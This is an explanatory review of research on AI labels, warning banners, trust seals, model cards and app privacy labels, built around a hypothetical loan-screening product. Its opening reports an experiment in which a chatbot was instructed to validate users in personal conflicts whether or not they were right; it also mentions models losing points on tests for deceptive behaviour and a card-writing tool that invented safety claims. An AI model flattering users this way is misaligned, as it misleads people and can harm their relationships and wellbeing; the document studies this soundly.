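A general warning was much less effective against sycophancy, or flattery by chatbots. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to talk to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified.

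One group had no label, and the others saw a banner above the whole conversation. The mildest banner stated only that the chatbot was AI and had no detectable effect on any measure. A stronger one added that the chatbot might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The strongest also warned that this had harmed people's relationships and wellbeing. The table gives the effects of the two stronger banners in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals for the measures of influence.

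| Outcome | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Intention to repair the relationship | +0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

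Both warnings lowered people's opinion of the chatbot. Neither reliably made them less sure they had been right, or more willing to apologise or change. All the effects were small. An effect of 0.1 is a shift of 0.15 points on a seven-point scale if answers typically vary by about 1.5 points.

The warnings may still have influenced people's judgement. The researchers decided in advance that an improvement of less than 0.15 would be too small to matter. Of the four intervals for influence, only the one for the strongest warning's effect on the intention to repair the relationship rules out an improvement that large. The other three results are inconclusive. The warnings' estimated effects on people's belief that they were right (−0.08 and −0.09) are also nearly as large as their effects on trust in the chatbot's performance (−0.11), although only the effects on trust were statistically significant.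 The results therefore support a weaker contrast than the paper's title suggests.

Even so, the warnings had little effect. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works through feelings, since people felt just as understood and validated by the chatbot with the warnings as without them. People may also believe that flattery affects others more than themselves. The researchers cannot tell how much of the chatbot's influence remained, because every participant talked to a flattering chatbot. They also measured people's opinions and intentions immediately after the conversation, so they do not know who later apologised.

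### When labels help

These experiments differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can suggest why some labels worked but can't prove it.

| Label | Did it give a figure? | Did people have a better option? | Was there a right answer? | Did decisions improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of ten systems (Erlei and colleagues) | Yes | Usually, a better system or their own answer | Yes | Yes, unless nearly all the systems were bad |
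| Accuracy of a bad adviser (Bhattacharya and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, their own guess | Yes | Probably |
| Accuracy of a good adviser (Bhattacharya and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, the adviser's guess | Yes | No more than without the label |
| Overall accuracy of one AI (Behzad and colleagues) | Yes | Barely, since people and AI were about equal | Yes | Not significantly |
| Confidence in each prediction (Behzad and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, their own judgement in doubtful cases | Yes | Probably |
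| General warning about errors (Vicente and Matute) | No | Yes, their own eyes | Yes | Yes, but people did better without AI |
| Warning about flattery (Ibrahim and colleagues) | No | No | Not one that the researchers knew | Not reliably |

A number helps people compare products, but it seems to be neither necessary nor enough for a label to work. The general warning about errors worked without one, and the statement that an AI was right 80% of the time had very little effect.

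Having a better option seems to matter more. Every label that improved decisions gave people a reason to do something else that was easy, such as clicking on another system or keeping their first guess. People who learned that their chatbot might be flattering them had nothing else to consult, and probably couldn't tell which of its remarks were flattery. The food label that improved whole shopping baskets also fits, because every product had a grade and a product with a better grade was usually close by.

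To improve decisions, a label also has to change what people believe. The label on the 60% adviser was accurate and easy to understand, but it didn't improve people's decisions because they had expected 60% anyway. A label that only confirms what buyers assume can still reassure them.

It is harder to tell whether labels work only for factual questions. The conflicts in the chatbot experiment had no agreed right answer, but participants also weren't given a figure or a better option. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving some participants a figure, such as how often the chatbot sides with users most people think are wrong, and others a button that shows the other person's side of the argument. If only the button helped, the lack of a better option would be the more likely problem.

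By these standards, LoanScreen's card should help most when a lender is choosing among several products that have results from the same test. It should help less once the lender has bought LoanScreen and the officer can only accept or override its recommendations. The lender could help the officer by sending every young self-employed applicant to a second reviewer, if that reviewer judges those cases better than LoanScreen does.

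### From a one-line label to a model card

The sentence that disclosed an adviser's accuracy in the lie-detection experiment had 24 words, and the longest warning about flattery had 30. The 18 popular model cards that Wu and colleagues read by hand had a median length of about 1,040 words, and 17 included computer code. Readers of these cards have to find the important figure before it can influence a decision, whereas people in the experiments had it in front of them or, at most, had to move the cursor to see it.

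The experimental labels were also unusually relevant. Bhattacharya and colleagues told people how many of the five transcripts in front of them the AI had got right. For LoanScreen, this would be like knowing its accuracy on next month's applicants. A real card can only report results from past cases, usually someone else's. Chae and colleagues cite research that found a significant gap between the performance providers claim for their models and how those models perform in independent use.

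Some of the labels in the simulated market were badly misleading too. A bad system could have a test accuracy of 90% but be right only 15% of the time. The labels still helped because only one in three bad systems had the high figure. In the market where six in ten systems are bad, delegation is no longer worthwhile once more than about 58% of the bad ones have the high figure. If all of them have it, the label is useless, because a system with the high figure is no more likely to be good than any other. Buyers of real AI products usually don't know what percentage of bad systems have misleadingly high figures.

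In other ways, the experiments may underestimate how much labels can help. The participants were mostly unfamiliar with the tasks, had only a few dollars at stake and worked alone. A purchasing team can spend a week on a choice, question the vendor and test the product on its own cases.

None of these experiments asked professional buyers to choose between products using full model cards. Researchers could test this by running LoanScreen and several competing products on past loans whose outcomes are known. They could then give some lenders' purchasing staff the full cards, others one-line summaries and others only the sales pages, and ask each lender which product, if any, it would buy. They would score each lender by how well its chosen product, or its own staff if it chose none, did on loans like the ones it makes.

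## Whether labels make people trust AI too much

If LoanScreen had the "Fair Lending Tested" seal, loan officers might rely on it more. Suppose an officer judging alone assesses 75% of applicants correctly in any group. LoanScreen correctly assesses 94% of salaried applicants aged 25 and over, and 68% of self-employed applicants under 25. The table shows what happens if the seal leads the officer to leave a random 80% of applications to LoanScreen instead of a random half.

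| Share left to LoanScreen | Right decisions per 1,000 salaried applicants, 25 and over | Right decisions per 1,000 self-employed applicants, under 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 845 | 715 |
| 80% | 902 | 694 |

A survey asking officers how much they trust LoanScreen would show a single increase in trust, but not that the increase helped in one group and did harm in the other. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) describes a more direct measure, which is how often people agree with a system's wrong outputs. Researchers can use it only if they know which outputs are wrong. Most studies of trust labels describe imaginary products that produce no outputs, so they can show that a label raises trust but not that it raises trust too far.

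### Traffic lights on fridges and voice assistants

Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, tested a trustworthiness label on 100 German speakers in Germany and Austria. The label looked like a horizontal traffic light, with green, yellow or red showing how well a product met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI. Participants read about the criteria beforehand but did not learn how the seven were combined into one colour.

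Each participant rated 16 fictional smart fridges and voice assistants with AI-generated pictures and brand logos. A quarter had no label, and the rest were split evenly between the three label colours. Half had an advertising slogan, such as "Listens. Thinks things through." Participants looked at each product for at least four seconds, then rated their trust in it, acceptance of it and intention to use it.

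All three ratings rose as the label went from red to yellow to green. In a later stage, participants compared two labels and stated how much more they would pay for the product with the better one. The extra amount was smallest for yellow over red. Participants didn't have to spend any money, so these amounts may be higher than what they would actually pay.

The label did not affect opinions of the brands. The results were about 25 times more likely if the label had no effect than if it had one, although participants had seen each brand with its label only once. Pfeuffer had hoped to test whether labels protect people from advertising, but this wasn't possible because the slogans had no effect either, even on products without a label.

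People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly reacted more strongly to the label, giving green products higher ratings and red products lower ones than other participants did. Pfeuffer warns that this pattern may come partly from people who rated everything low and so had little room to go lower.

The colours were assigned to products at random, so a green fridge was no better than a red one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the colour itself caused the difference in trust. It also suggests that a green label awarded by mistake would raise trust about as much as a deserved one.

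### What people assume when there is no label

Participants rated products without a label about the same as products with a yellow one. On a trust scale from 1 to 5, unlabelled fridges averaged 2.54 and unlabelled voice assistants 2.41, so people slightly distrusted them. They still trusted them more than products with a red label.

Suppose labelling is voluntary and a shop sells 12 voice assistants, of which four deserve a green label, four yellow and four red. If buyers treat an unlabelled product as yellow, makers of the green products gain by using the label and makers of the red ones gain by avoiding it. Makers of the yellow products gain nothing from a label, so they probably won't pay for an assessment.

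| | No scheme | Voluntary scheme | Compulsory scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products with a label | 0 | 4, all green | 12 |
| Good products that buyers trust too little | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak products that buyers trust too much | 4 | 4 | 0 |

In this example, the voluntary scheme helps the good products but doesn't change the overtrust in weak ones. A label with three grades would in practice become a seal of approval, because shoppers would see only green labels. The unraveling argument relies on buyers assuming the worst about an unlabelled product, but Pfeuffer's participants assumed it was middling.

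This was a sensible guess in the experiment, although Pfeuffer calls it a bias. Participants saw equal numbers of red, yellow and green products, and nothing suggested that a maker had chosen to leave a label off. Shoppers who knew that labelling was voluntary might be more suspicious.

However, Pfeuffer had found the same pattern in 2025, in a study of 102 people who rated the unlabelled products before they saw any colours, so they can't have been averaging the colours. They may have chosen the middle of the scale because they had no other information. Together, the two studies make it likely that many people give an unknown AI product a middling rating. Neither study tested what people assume when they know that the maker could have had the product graded and didn't.

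Pfeuffer concludes that graded labels should be compulsory, but acknowledges that nobody yet has adequate objective criteria for assigning the grades. Without such criteria, a compulsory label could put green on the wrong products and mislead people, since the colours in the experiment influenced participants even though they were assigned at random.

### Seals that do not cover accuracy

A seal has no negative rating, so it can only raise trust in the product that carries it or leave trust unchanged. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, studied the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss seal for digital services. Its 35 criteria cover security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. None of these categories covers how often an AI system is right, since "reliability" here concerns matters such as keeping the service running.

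The researchers surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, matched to the census by age and gender. Each person chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison). They rated both from 0 to 100, learned about the seal, and then rated the same two systems again as if each had received it.

| | Before the seal | With the seal | Change |
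|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | +9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | +8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | +6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 | +4.6 |

These gains may be inflated, because no control group rated the systems twice without a seal. Participants could easily guess that the researchers expected the second rating to be higher, and they had just spent several minutes considering the seal's merits.

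Some extra trust would be reasonable, because the seal is evidence that a lender's AI keeps applicants' data safe, and a company that passes one audit may be more careful in general. But 70.9% of participants also said they would be more likely to accept an AI's decision or recommendation if it had the seal. That is harder to justify for a loan refusal, because the audit did not check whether the AI refuses the right people.

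The researchers also interviewed 12 people, some of whom warned that a seal without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". One suggested adding a criterion for how often the AI had been right. The existing criteria also caused some confusion. The meaning of security matched what 11 of the 12 had expected, but the meaning of "fair user interaction" matched what only two had expected.

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that AI seals generally made no difference, raising trust only among people who trusted the institution behind them. Participants understood seals for verification the least but wanted verification the most. Research on website seals may explain the mixed results. It suggests that a seal helps a doubtful site but adds little once a site seems trustworthy enough. The Swiss survey fits this idea, since the seal added most where trust was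 lowest, which was in medical, hiring and loan decisions. Misplaced trust would also do the most damage in those decisions.

### A mathematical proof for a robo-advisor

A robo-advisor is a program that invests people's money for them. Testers can try one on many imaginary clients, but a method called formal verification can prove a claim about every possible client, such as that the program recommends a low-risk portfolio to anyone who wants to avoid risk. The proof would not show that the portfolio will make money.

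Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could give any part of it to an adviser at an online bank. Each person got either a human adviser or one of three versions of "FinBot", chosen at random. One version had no quality check. Another had a certificate from TÜV, a German inspection body well known for checking cars, and the third had a mathematical proof. Participants who got a certified or proven version also read a sentence on what the certificate or proof did not guarantee.

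| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Felt understanding of the adviser (1 to 5) | Mean investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no check | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, proven | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof raised trust in FinBot, and the differences in investment between the three versions were not statistically significant (p = 0.54). The median investment was €15,000 higher for the proven version than for the unchecked one, but medians can jump when people choose round numbers, as many did here. The gap in means between the same two versions was about €4,300, with a 95% margin of error of roughly €7,600 either way.

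The researchers suggest that seals might influence people's behaviour without their noticing. If so, surveys about trust would miss some of the overtrust that labels cause. But this experiment doesn't show that seals have this effect, and participants weren't risking their own money.

News about results had a much larger effect. The researchers told half the participants that their adviser had gained 10% a year over five years and the other half that it had lost 3% a year, mentioning market conditions as one of the reasons. People who heard about a gain rated the adviser's dependability at 4.91 out of 7, against 3.42 for those who heard about a loss. Five years in a rising market can make a mediocre adviser look good, so people can also overtrust an AI system that has no label.

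### Calling a car's AI "trustworthy"

Dorsch and Deroy (2024) tested whether the choice of word matters in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*. Their 478 participants read a definition of either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", then three stories about AI that helps drivers plan, park and steer. The stories were identical except for that word.

Calling the AI "trustworthy" rather than "reliable" made no significant difference to how much people blamed it, how accountable they held it or how confident they would be using it. Average confidence in driving with the AI was 3.42 out of 5 for "trustworthy" and 3.50 for "reliable". Overall acceptance and intention to use the AI did not differ significantly either.

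Only two of the 13 outcomes differed. People who read "trustworthy" were more likely to think that the AI would be easy to learn (p = 0.048) and that such technologies "care about our well-being" (p = 0.003). If the 13 comparisons were independent, there would be about an even chance of at least one such difference by luck, so the first result is weak. The second is stronger, but the definition of trustworthy AI that participants had just read mentioned caring about ethical norms, so they may have been repeating it. The experiment had no group without a label, so it can't show whether either word raises trust above its usual level.

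### A certified system with known errors

*Certified But Imperfect* (2026), as summarised by OwnYourAI, is more useful for judging overtrust because its AI gave real advice and the researchers varied how reliable it was. Its 644 participants used the AI to identify bacterial infestations, and some learned that it was certified.

Before people used the AI, certification raised their average trust from 3.19 to 3.53 and lowered their vigilance from 3.87 to 3.67. After they had used it, its reliability influenced both most, and certification no longer had a direct effect on either. A certified system that performed badly disappointed people more than an uncertified one did, and this disappointment lowered their trust in it.

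Certification also had the benefit of making people more likely to follow an unreliable system's advice when the advice was correct. Appropriate reliance requires rejecting incorrect advice as well.

These results suggest that experience can correct the overtrust a seal creates, at least when users can tell how well the AI is doing. A lender using LoanScreen would find that hard to tell, because it has to wait to see which borrowers repay. Certification could therefore affect trust in LoanScreen for much longer than it did in the experiment.

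### How an accurate label could still mislead

An accurate label can still make people too trusting if they think it covers more than it does. Tausch and colleagues describe 1999 research on WebTrust, a seal for online shops. The seal certified a shop's business and security practices, but shoppers who saw it expected better products. The sugary soft drink's "health halo" may be similar.

The evidence on AI labels is suggestive. Pfeuffer's 2025 study used the same traffic light, but only to rate data security and privacy. Trust rose with the colour in both studies, which would be expected if people react to green and pay little attention to what it measures. But better privacy is also a reason to trust a voice assistant somewhat more. *Believing without Seeing* comes closer to testing whether people ignore what a label measures, since giving the same score a different name barely changed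 how they used the AI. A more direct experiment would show people a privacy seal and ask how often they expect the system to be right.

People may also take an official-looking design for an official endorsement. Most of the evidence for this comes from outside AI. In *Britain's Trust Problem*, a survey by the company Amtivo, 31.9% of 1,560 UK adults thought they recognised at least one of three invented trust marks. But people don't necessarily trust a mark because they think they recognise it. In the robo-advisor study, even the name of a famous inspection body did not raise trust in FinBot. Wischnewski and colleagues found that seals worked only for people who trusted the issuer, which also suggests that looking official is not enough.

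Finally, detail can reassure people even if they don't read it. A lender may see a two-page card full of figures and assume the product is good without reading the row that shows 68%. In Pfeuffer's 2025 study, text labels produced more trust and less anxiety than traffic lights that conveyed the same information, although people would pay more for products with the traffic light. In the robo-advisor study, people felt they understood FinBot better when they knew about the proof, but they did not trust it more. Neither study used anything as long as a model card. Researchers could test the effect of detail by giving people short and long cards for the same model and counting how many of its errors they accept.

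### Labels that lower trust

Defenders of graded labels can reply that overtrust is mainly a problem with seals. In Pfeuffer's experiment, a red light made people trust less than they did with no label, as they should when a product is weak. Accuracy figures can also make people more cautious, as they did with the worst adviser in the lie-detection experiment. Even the warnings about flattery slightly lowered trust in the chatbot.

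This is a good argument for grades over seals, provided that weak products have to display their grades. But a single grade raises or lowers trust for all applicants at once. A green light on LoanScreen would encourage the officer to rely on it for young self-employed applicants, while a red light would discourage its use for older salaried applicants, for whom it does better than the officer.

A breakdown by group could avoid both mistakes. If it led the officer to leave 80% of the older salaried applications to LoanScreen but only 20% of those from the young self-employed, the officer would make 902 right decisions per 1,000 for the first group and 736 for the second. The first figure is as good as with the seal, and the second is better than with or without it.

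## How complete and accurate published labels are

A breakdown by group would help the loan officer use LoanScreen in the right cases, but only if the vendor publishes one and the figures are true. Completeness and accuracy are separate problems, because a card can have an entry in every section and still give a false accuracy figure. Researchers have much more evidence on completeness, since they can count a card's sections without running the model.

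The breakdown is among the items most often missing. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* describes how researchers sorted the cards of 48 popular Hugging Face models into a standard template based on the one by Mitchell and colleagues. The researchers deliberately chose long cards, with at least 1,000 words of description, but 44 of the 48 gave no results for combinations of groups, where a figure like LoanScreen's 68% would appear.

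### What model cards leave out

The largest survey, by Liang and colleagues, is now mostly of historical interest. It covers Hugging Face as of October 1, 2022, when 32,111 of the site's 74,970 models, about 43%, had a card. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
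| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Some sections had little useful content. Only 26.9% of evaluation sections (about 4% of all cards) discussed results, usually as averages over a whole test set. Among the 100 most-downloaded models, 89.2% of limitations sections contained disclaimers, such as a statement that the model is not meant for production use, compared with 11.6% of all limitations sections. Popular models' cards were therefore longer partly because their makers disclaimed responsibility more often.

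Cards look even less complete when researchers read them by hand. Oreamuno and colleagues examined a random sample of 378 cards from July 2022. About 52% had a heading for intended use, but more than half of those headings (31% of the sample) had nothing under them. One card (0.3%) had a section on ethical considerations. Dataset cards were no better on the questions that datasheets were designed to answer. Of the 321 that the researchers read, 18% described the source of the data and 12% described the people who had labelled it.

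Nearly all popular models now have cards. Chae and colleagues found one for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models in January 2026. About 85% of the models had an explicit licence and 75% had some safety information, but only 21% had an acceptable-use policy.

People who build on a model also run into problems when its card doesn't list the other models it learned from. Suppose a company adapts an open-weight model to answer borrowers' questions, and the model refuses to discuss bankruptcy. The company usually can't tell from the card whether the model's maker intended this or the model picked it up from another model's output during training. If someone later finds a fault in that other model, the company won't know that its own product may be affected.

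Cards can also omit rules that the maker has published elsewhere. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but Chae and colleagues found that the cards and licences did not mention it. Most Qwen models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants broad rights and does not restrict what the model is used for. Someone who read the card and the licence could still break the policy without knowing it existed.

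Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, read 100 Hugging Face model cards and counted any mention of a topic, however brief. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation measures and computing needs. About 65% mentioned safety tests and 60% mentioned bias, often superficially. The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for information about usage and eight for the licence. A lender comparing LoanScreen with three rivals might have to look under four headings for the same fact, and could easily conclude that one vendor had left it out.

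Model cards do worse against a stricter standard. Puhlfürß and colleagues drew up 43 ethical requirements from 26 guidelines and several other sources, then checked ten cards against them. Five cards came from a group that earlier studies had praised, and together they covered 13 of the requirements. The other five were for trending models and covered 11. No card explained how users could find out why a model produced an output, and only one reported on an audit.

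Some of these omissions are reasonable. One requirement is to explain how people will know they are dealing with an AI, which depends largely on whoever builds the finished product. But the model's maker is best placed to test for bias, and the cards mostly noted that bias was possible without describing how anyone had tested for it.

### What the largest developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies behind the best-known general-purpose models on 100 items. Of these, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use and effects.

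The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their own practices, and scored 13 of them. Seven of the 13 wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public information, using an AI agent to look for anything they had missed. After scoring the reports, they discussed them with the companies. Companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures willingness to take part.

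| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score out of 100 | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

The 17-point fall in the average score in 2025 exaggerates how much companies have cut back on disclosure. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the index, explains that the researchers changed the list of items and made several harder to satisfy. They also scored DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14) for the first time. Without these four companies, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

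Some of the decline is real, however. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. These drops are probably too large to be due to the new list alone, since Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost six points or fewer. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

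The three highest scorers, IBM (95), Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Together with Amazon, they earned about five times as many points as the other companies for disclosing the resources behind their models. This is consistent with professional buyers demanding better documentation, but four companies are a small group, and Amazon scored far below the other three. Wan and colleagues think the scores mainly reflect how much each company prioritizes transparency.

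A company's ranking also depends heavily on what the researchers count. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models grade the public documentation of 50 models, with 45% of the marks for safety tests and critical risks. xAI scored about 80%, among the best, in the same month that it tied for last place in the Stanford index with 14 out of 100. Its documentation concentrated on topics such as refusals and resistance to misuse, while about a third of the index's points are for data, computing power and other resources.

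Large gaps remained despite the emphasis on safety. Tests for deceptive behaviour were worth four points per model, and the 50 models together lost 148 of the 200 available points. They also lost 124 of 200 points for hallucinations and 116 of 200 for child safety.

### Results that outsiders cannot repeat

None of these scores measures whether the documents are true. A company could earn points in the Stanford index for a wrong figure if it published enough detail. Wan and colleagues found that companies often disclosed too little about their methods for anyone else to repeat their tests and check the results. The index has separate items for whether a company publishes the code and prompts behind its tests of capabilities, risks and safeguards.

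No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Overlap can inflate a score that a company reports honestly. Suppose 2,000 of LoanScreen's 10,000 test loans had also been in its training data, and it had memorised their outcomes. It would then have been right about all 2,000 and 7,200 of the other 8,000, which gives the 92% on its card. Its accuracy on new loans would be 90%, no better than approving everybody.

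It is much less clear how often published results are wrong than how often they are missing. If an outsider repeats a test and gets a lower score, the company may have exaggerated its score, or the outsider may have used a different prompt. Wan and colleagues cite research in which seemingly minor details of a test greatly changed the result.

Some errors can be found without running a test, because a model's own documents give different figures. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* reports two examples. The paper for OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper describes an input with 80 channels, but the settings file for one version specifies 128, probably because the paper describes an earlier version. The paper for the language model BLOOM lists a vocabulary of 250,680, but the settings file lists 250,880. These differences would not matter to most users, but they show how easily a careful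 writer could copy a wrong number into a card.

### False entries in app privacy labels

Phone apps provide better evidence on accuracy, because researchers can compare an app's label with what the app does. In December 2020 Apple introduced privacy labels, on which app makers state what data they collect and why. Apple does not verify these statements.

For *Lalaine*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2022) built a program that opened each app, moved through its screens and recorded the data it sent over the internet. The program then inferred why the app collected each item and compared the result with the label. Of the 5,102 apps it fully tested, 3,423 (67%) had an inaccurate label. In 3,281 apps the label omitted data the app collected, in 1,628 it gave the wrong purpose, and in 677 it gave only some of the purposes. Many apps had more than one of these problems.

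The 67% applies to the apps the researchers tested, not to the whole App Store. They started with 366,685 apps but could not run them all, so they concentrated on apps that used sensitive functions of the phone or had labels that conflicted with their privacy policies. These apps were more likely than average to have label errors. But an automatic test can miss data that an app sends only in unusual circumstances, so some of the apps that passed may also have had false labels.

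Other studies compare labels with privacy policies or with each other, which is quicker but less conclusive. *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023) describes a Mozilla study of 40 top Android apps, in which almost 80% of the labels were inconsistent with the app's privacy policy. But the policy could be the inaccurate document, since a cautious lawyer may reserve the right to collect data that the app never collects. *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 100,000 apps available on both iPhone and Android, in which the two labels disagreed for 60% of apps. The two versions of an app may handle data differently, so some of these disagreements may not be errors.

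Privacy labels on newer devices still contain false entries. *AVP-Inspect* (2026) tested apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset and found 1,785 violations of their labels. About 63% were omissions. The rest came from 64 apps that collected data despite specific denials on their labels.

Many app makers probably made honest mistakes. Apps often include code from other companies, for advertising or for measuring use, and the app maker has to declare whatever that code collects. Xiao and colleagues checked 18 guides these companies had written to help app makers fill in the label, and 14 were incomplete, wrong or vague. Code from one company, Flurry, collected precise locations through 76 apps, but its guide did not tell app makers to declare this. *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) also cites a study that found both over-reporting and under-reporting on Google Play labels. The over-reporting was probably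 accidental, since app makers have little to gain from declaring things they don't do.

A false entry on a model card can be harder to catch than one on an app's privacy label. An outsider can detect an app sending out a phone's location, but usually can't tell from LoanScreen's recommendations what share of its training data came from young self-employed borrowers.

Evidence from app labels also weighs against the view that labels lead makers to improve their products. *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* describes a comparison of 1,759 iPhone apps before and after the labels were introduced, which concluded that the labels had not changed how the apps used data.

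### Why makers leave out bad news

A developer can run ten tests and publish only the three best results. Every number on the card would be true, but buyers would think the model was better than it is. Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that some developers treat model cards as marketing, because the cards they read emphasised advantages over competitors and covered risks in brief disclaimers.

Honest labels can also reduce sales. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023), a study of Apple's labels, cites research showing that demand for an app falls when its label discloses that it collects sensitive data. The study also reports that very few developers created a label voluntarily. Suppose that publishing the 68% figure would cost LoanScreen's vendor $50,000 in lost sales, and that there is a one in 50 chance of anyone discovering the omission. The vendor then profits by leaving the figure out unless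 getting caught would cost more than $2.5 million.

Some gaps have practical rather than strategic causes. Mamirov and colleagues point out that good documentation takes staff time, and that details about training can help competitors. The information is also often scattered among engineers who care about performance, safety staff who assess risks and a communications team that writes for the public. Because there are several competing formats and no agreed standard, each company decides how much documentation is enough.

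Makers have an incentive to write longer cards. In Liang and colleagues' survey, the cards of the 100 most-downloaded models averaged 521 words, compared with 191 for all cards, and their experiment with new cards gave weak evidence that detailed cards attract downloads. But a maker can lengthen a card with installation instructions and disclaimers without disclosing any of the model's weaknesses, and a language model can now write that text in minutes.

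### Cards written by language models

*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* tested two tools on the same 48 models. One, MCTidy, rearranges an existing card into standard sections and is supposed to add nothing. It kept a median of 93.8% of the original information and put nearly all of it in the right place. But a researcher who compared each new card with a checklist of facts from the old one found invented or misinterpreted material in 147 of the 1,440 sections.

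The sections on intended users and ethical considerations had the most errors, with 15 cards affected in each. MCTidy often generated text saying that a model was for "researchers, developers, businesses, and educators" when the original card named only some of these groups or none. In ten cards, it copied the template's instructions into the ethics section. For one DeepSeek model, it added broad claims about safety practices that were not in the original card. A buyer could easily take such text as evidence that the maker had thought about safety.

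The other tool, MCGenie, writes a card from scratch using a model's files and research paper. The researchers removed the human-written cards and had other language models check each section against the files MCGenie cited. These models found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards and one to three faulty sections in each of the rest. About 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size, and about 23% were unsupported guesses. In one case, MCGenie inferred a model's language specialisation from its name.

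These results may be too favourable. One of the jury's two main members was Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that had generated the cards, and a section counted as wrong only if two jurors agreed. Nobody checked the jury's verdicts by hand. The 48 models were unusually popular and well documented. MCGenie depended more on the research papers than on any other kind of file, and many models have no paper.

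*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 2,541 models and datasets. Ten language models wrote cards using only the research papers. The researchers compared these cards with reference cards that other language models had compiled from the papers, the code and the Hugging Face pages. Human experts rated a sample of 100 reference cards as clearly better than unedited drafts.

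On average, the language models filled in more than 70% of the expected fields on a model's basic details and performance, but fewer than half on ethics and maintenance. The best, a version of Qwen3, scored 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness to its sources on model cards but left out 21% of the fields. Giving it the code and web pages as well barely changed its completeness, so a lack of source material does not fully explain the missing fields. Its lead over the others may be partly an artefact, because the same model selected the evidence for the reference cards.

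Automation works better for information the software can measure itself. Few cards in Liang and colleagues' survey had a section on environmental impact, and about 85% of those sections came from tools that built the model and wrote part of its card. These tools could track carbon emissions during training, so the maker did not have to remember or estimate them.

MCGenie, which only reads existing files, added few of the missing results for combinations of groups. Of its 48 new cards, 41 still had none, compared with 44 of the originals.

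## How labels are audited and kept up to date

A language model could fill in every section of LoanScreen's card in a few minutes, and a reviewer who looked only for empty sections would approve it. Calling a card "audited" therefore means little unless the reader knows what the auditor checked.

### Four levels of checking

| What the check confirms | What the checker needs | Who can do it | What it can miss |
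|---|---|---|---|
| The card exists | The web page | The provider, the site that hosts the model, any buyer | A card with nothing in it |
| Its fields have entries | The card and a list of fields | The same people, or a paid certifier | An invented accuracy figure |
| Someone else gets the same results | The model, the test data and the exact test settings | An independent evaluator, a certifier or a regulator | A test unlike the lender's own borrowers |
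| Its claims hold where people use the system | Records of the system's recommendations and what happened afterwards | The lender, or an auditor who can see its records | Anything that changes after the check |

Software can already do the first two checks cheaply. Mamirov and colleagues spent less than $3 in total on having language models grade the public documentation of 50 models. The method needs no cooperation from providers, but it would give full marks to a detailed false entry.

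Reproducing a result is much harder, especially for the vague safety disclaimers that Chae and colleagues found on many cards. LoanScreen's card at least describes its test, but the test data are 10,000 people's loan records, which the vendor probably can't hand over, so an evaluator might have to work on the vendor's computers. Repeating the test would also repeat any flaws in it, such as including test loans that were also in the training data.

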